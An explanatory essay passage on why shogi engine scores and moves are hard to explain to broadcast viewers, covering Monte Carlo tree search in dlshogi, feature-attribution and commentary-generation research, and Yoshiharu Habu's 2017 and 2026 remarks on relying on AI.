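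Commentators fill much of this gap in a title match. But *コーパスとゲーム木の自動対応付けに基づく将棋解説文生成* (亀甲, 2017), a thesis on automatic commentary, pointed out that there are too few experts to explain every game, and that an engine's search results are not always easy for people to understand.

### Why the reasons are hard to extract

Part of the trouble is that the scores come from a network trained on a huge number of positions, not from rules its developers wrote, such as "an exposed king is bad". Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its scores are accurate, and none of those numbers need correspond to an idea that a player would recognise. 廣瀬, 和賀 and 末永 (2023), in *解釈が容易な特徴量を用いたFeature Attributionに基づく将棋AIの指し手の解釈可能性向上手法*, say that this is especially a problem when people use engines for study or commentary.

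The search makes a score even harder to explain. In the 19-move mate that Fujii missed in August 2026, the defender had nine turns. If there were two possible replies at each turn, a complete explanation would have to cover up to 512 lines of play. Even so, a forced mate is easier to explain than a middle-game position, because every line ends in a checkmate that a beginner can recognise rather than in another score from the network.

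The large-network engine dlshogi doesn't use the alternation of highest and lowest scores described earlier. It uses a Monte Carlo tree search, which 池田 and 鶴岡 (2025), in *Policy-Value Monte-Carlo 木探索を用いた将棋の解説文に出現する手順の予測*, set out in its general form. For each position, the network gives an expected win rate and a probability for every legal move. The search works its way down the tree of moves again and again, each time following the move with the highest value of

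W/N + c × P × √T / (1 + N)

Here N is the number of times the search has tried the move, W is the sum of the win rates it found there, P is the network's probability for the move, and T is the total number of visits to all moves in that position. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that look promising at first sight but have had few visits, and the constant c sets the weight of this second term. When the search ends, the engine plays the move with the most visits. So the literal answer to "why this move?" is that the search visited it most often, which doesn't help a viewer.

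### Showing which pieces matter

Researchers can still find out what an engine's output depends on. Ota and Nakazawa (2024) did this for dlshogi in *Visualization Methods for the Decision-Making Basis of Shogi AI Moves*, using piece attacks, the squares that each piece attacks. Their method identifies the attacks that matter most to the network's win rate and move probabilities. When they measured the attacks' influence, the top-ranked one had a large effect on both. They also used the method to visualise the search's prediction.

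Ota and Nakazawa wanted to help spectators as well as players. A highlighted line from a bishop to the enemy king would at least show a viewer where to look. But their result is about the engine, not what viewers understand, and a viewer would still have to work out why the bishop matters.

廣瀬 and colleagues have the same complaint about heat maps, which colour the important squares, so they tried listing facts about the board instead. Their method makes many altered copies of a position by removing, swapping or reshuffling pieces, and measures how the engine's score for a move changes relative to its scores for the other legal moves. A fact ranks highly if the changes are larger on boards where it no longer holds.

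In one example, the second player can force mate in three by moving a promoted bishop to 3-9. For the engine Suisho 5, the list includes the facts that no enemy piece attacks 3-9 and that 2-8 is empty. Both make sense, and a commentator might well cite them, since nothing can capture the bishop and its path to the king is clear.

The lists did badly in an accuracy test. For each of 500 positions from professional games, 廣瀬 and colleagues gave dlshogi a blank input and added the facts back in order of importance. If the order is right, dlshogi should soon favour the chosen move. On a scale from 0 to 1, the method scored 0.256, compared with 0.663 for the group's earlier method, which works only with dlshogi.

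The earlier method changes one input at a time, even if this creates an impossible board, such as one with a pawn that doesn't attack the square in front of it. The newer method moves whole pieces, so several facts change together and an irrelevant one can be counted as relevant. The test also adds inputs one at a time, which probably favours the earlier method, but the gap is wide. A viewer could be given a readable list that has little to do with the engine's choice.

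### Commentary from 700,000 sentences

佐々木 and 関 trained a program to imitate human commentators instead. They collected about 12,000 annotated games from the website of the Meijin match and its qualifying league. A filter removed sentences containing words such as "lunch", "snack" and "temperature". Five people labelled 10,000 of the remaining sentences by topic, and a language model labelled the rest. Excluding general information, 696,054 sentences remained.

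| What the sentence is about | Share |
|---|---|
| Moves that a player could choose or could have chosen | 45% |
| What the move does | 32% |
| Features of the position | 13% |
| Castles and openings | 6% |
| Who is ahead | 3% |
| How good the move is | 1% |

A score covers only the topics in the last two rows, about 4% of the commentary. The language model was poor at recognising judgments of a move, but these two topics also made up about 4% of the sentences that people labelled. Saying who is ahead takes few words, so the share understates how much readers care about it. Still, the commentators spent nearly half their sentences on alternatives, and a list of top-ranked moves names a few of these without explaining them.

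佐々木 and 関 then trained a separate model for each topic. Each model receives the move number, the move and the position, and writes a sentence. They scored the sentences from 0 to 1 by counting the pairs of words shared with the human comments. Castles and openings did best at 0.17, followed by descriptions of moves at 0.16, and the other topics scored between 0.10 and 0.12. These scores understate the quality of the sentences. The human and the program both described one attacking pawn move fairly, though the human wrote of a light jab and the program wrote that the player had started something on the sixth file.

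Some of the mistakes were serious, though. In one position, the human commentator thought the first player was on course to win, while the program wrote that the second player's win was becoming clear. 佐々木 and 関 blamed the lack of an engine score in the program's input and suggested adding one. When the program discussed alternatives, it often gave the same first move as the human but a different reply. The researchers thought fixing this would require a search.

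A program that names the castle and describes what a move does would help a beginner. It would be much less useful to someone who wants to know why the screen shows 80%. Because the program learned from people, it gives the kind of reason a person would give, which may be unrelated to the engine's calculation. Many viewers may not mind, since they probably want to understand the position more than the engine.

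池田 and 鶴岡 worked on the narrower problem of predicting which lines of play a commentator would mention. They trained a network on 103,389 games between strong programs, ran a search of about 1,000 steps from each position and kept the lines it visited most often. They compared these with the lines in 87 comments on the 2024 Eio title match. The best F1 score was 0.297, where 1 would mean the program and the commentators had chosen exactly the same lines.

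That result came with c set to 4, which gives extra weight to moves that look good at first sight. The usual setting of 1 scored 0.278. The difference is small but makes sense, because commentators often need to explain why the obvious move fails, and an engine's list of best moves would leave that move out.

池田 and 鶴岡 also describe a 2022 chess system that gave a large language model facts about the position. People liked its commentary, but its explanations of long lines were sometimes wrong. Language models have improved so much since then that this is weak evidence of what a current one could do with an engine's search results. But viewers who can't follow a long line still couldn't tell a correct explanation from a fluent but wrong one.

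### What Habu has said about relying on AI

Habu talked about the lack of reasons in July 2017, at a discussion held by the business federation Keidanren and published as *Society 5.0の鍵を握るAIと人の関係* (安西, 羽生 and 山西, 2017). The other speakers were Yuichiro Anzai, a cognitive scientist, and Kenichiro Yamanishi, the chairman of Mitsubishi Electric. Their subject was AI in industry and society, so applying the discussion to shogi viewers is an inference.

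Habu said that deep learning, the technique behind large neural networks, gives impressive results but is a black box. He thought AI would need a person or a mechanism to explain it properly, because somebody normally has to explain to users how a new technology works as it spreads. Anzai agreed that a shogi AI can't explain its moves, whereas people can explain theirs because they think in language.

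Yamanishi asked whether professionals understand why an AI's move is good before they copy it. Habu answered that, at a fundamental level, they probably don't. They learn from seeing things outside their experience, including moves he thought a human couldn't have played after a hundred years of thinking. So even experts were accepting some of the engine's conclusions without understanding the reasons. Viewers do this far more often, and they are less likely to discover their misunderstandings because they don't have to play the next move.

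Habu also thought that players find it hard to see how they make their choices with only human opinions to go on, and that the AI's view helps show them this, along with where they were strong or weak. A viewer might learn something similar when a commentator's favourite move scores badly and the commentator tries to work out why.

Habu also said that a creative idea scores badly at first, perhaps −300 or −500, so the AI rejects it. The usual formula converts those scores to win rates of 38% and 30%. But he said it is very common in real games for a player to make 10 or 20 moves with negative scores before the value turns positive.

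Viewers shouldn't conclude from this that every low score is wrong. If the idea works against the best defence, the engine missed something, and a stronger engine or a longer search should make that less common. If it works only because the opponent makes a mistake, the low score was accurate but didn't show how hard the position was to defend. Habu didn't say which case he had in mind. He mentioned that the newest programs were said to beat those from a year earlier nine times out of ten, so the engines of 2017 are a poor guide to how often today's engines miss a good idea.

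Habu also asked whether society should depend entirely on AI, because it couldn't recognise anything missing from its data. He said that a person who has seen a few drones knows what a drone is, but an AI has to be trained on them first. That example has dated, because current models are much better with unfamiliar things.

In *AIと未知*, the April 2026 essay with the helicopter comparison, Habu worries about people who meet something unfamiliar. Before AI, he writes, players climbed the mountain step by step and could keep thinking from what they had built up.

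Habu still welcomes AI as an aid to learning, but he thinks using it only to avoid tedious or difficult work is a waste. He suggests deliberately working without its guidance, by facing unfamiliar positions or by arguing with other people, making mistakes and reaching a conclusion together. He says he is still working out the right way to use AI himself.

### Where shogi is unusual

Viewers have good reason to trust an engine about who is ahead, even without an explanation. The rules are fixed, every game has a clear result, and the engines are far stronger than any person. People can therefore judge an engine by its record, either by playing it against other engines or by counting how often the leader won from positions it rated at 80%. Researchers learned from such counts that an engine can be good at picking the winner and still overstate the leader's chances in amateur games.

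Many machine judgments are harder to check than shogi scores. Habu said in 2017 that AI progresses quickly in fields like shogi, where a computer can settle everything in cyberspace, but would next move into the more complex and constrained real world. He noted that two engines could produce a complete game every second. Anzai contrasted this with medicine, where the data has to come from living people and collecting it is a problem in itself.

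Yamanishi's example was company management. Managers have to account for their decisions, and he doubted that an AI could do this if it produced statistical answers without understanding them. He also argued that people must decide what the goal is. Shogi players don't have to, because the rules define winning.

Even within shogi, an engine's good record is evidence only about the kinds of position that come up often. Its overall win rate would hardly reveal a weakness in rare ones, such as those with an advanced king, which Kaneko's two engines evaluated differently.

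Habu expected people to get used to AI as they had to automatic ticket gates, which met some resistance at first but which nobody notices now. The same seems to have happened with the percentages on shogi broadcasts. This is a reason for some care, because a viewer used to a reliable number in shogi might trust a similar-looking number elsewhere that nobody has tested. None of these studies involved asking viewers whether watching shogi had changed how they judge other AI systems, so it isn't known whether this happens.
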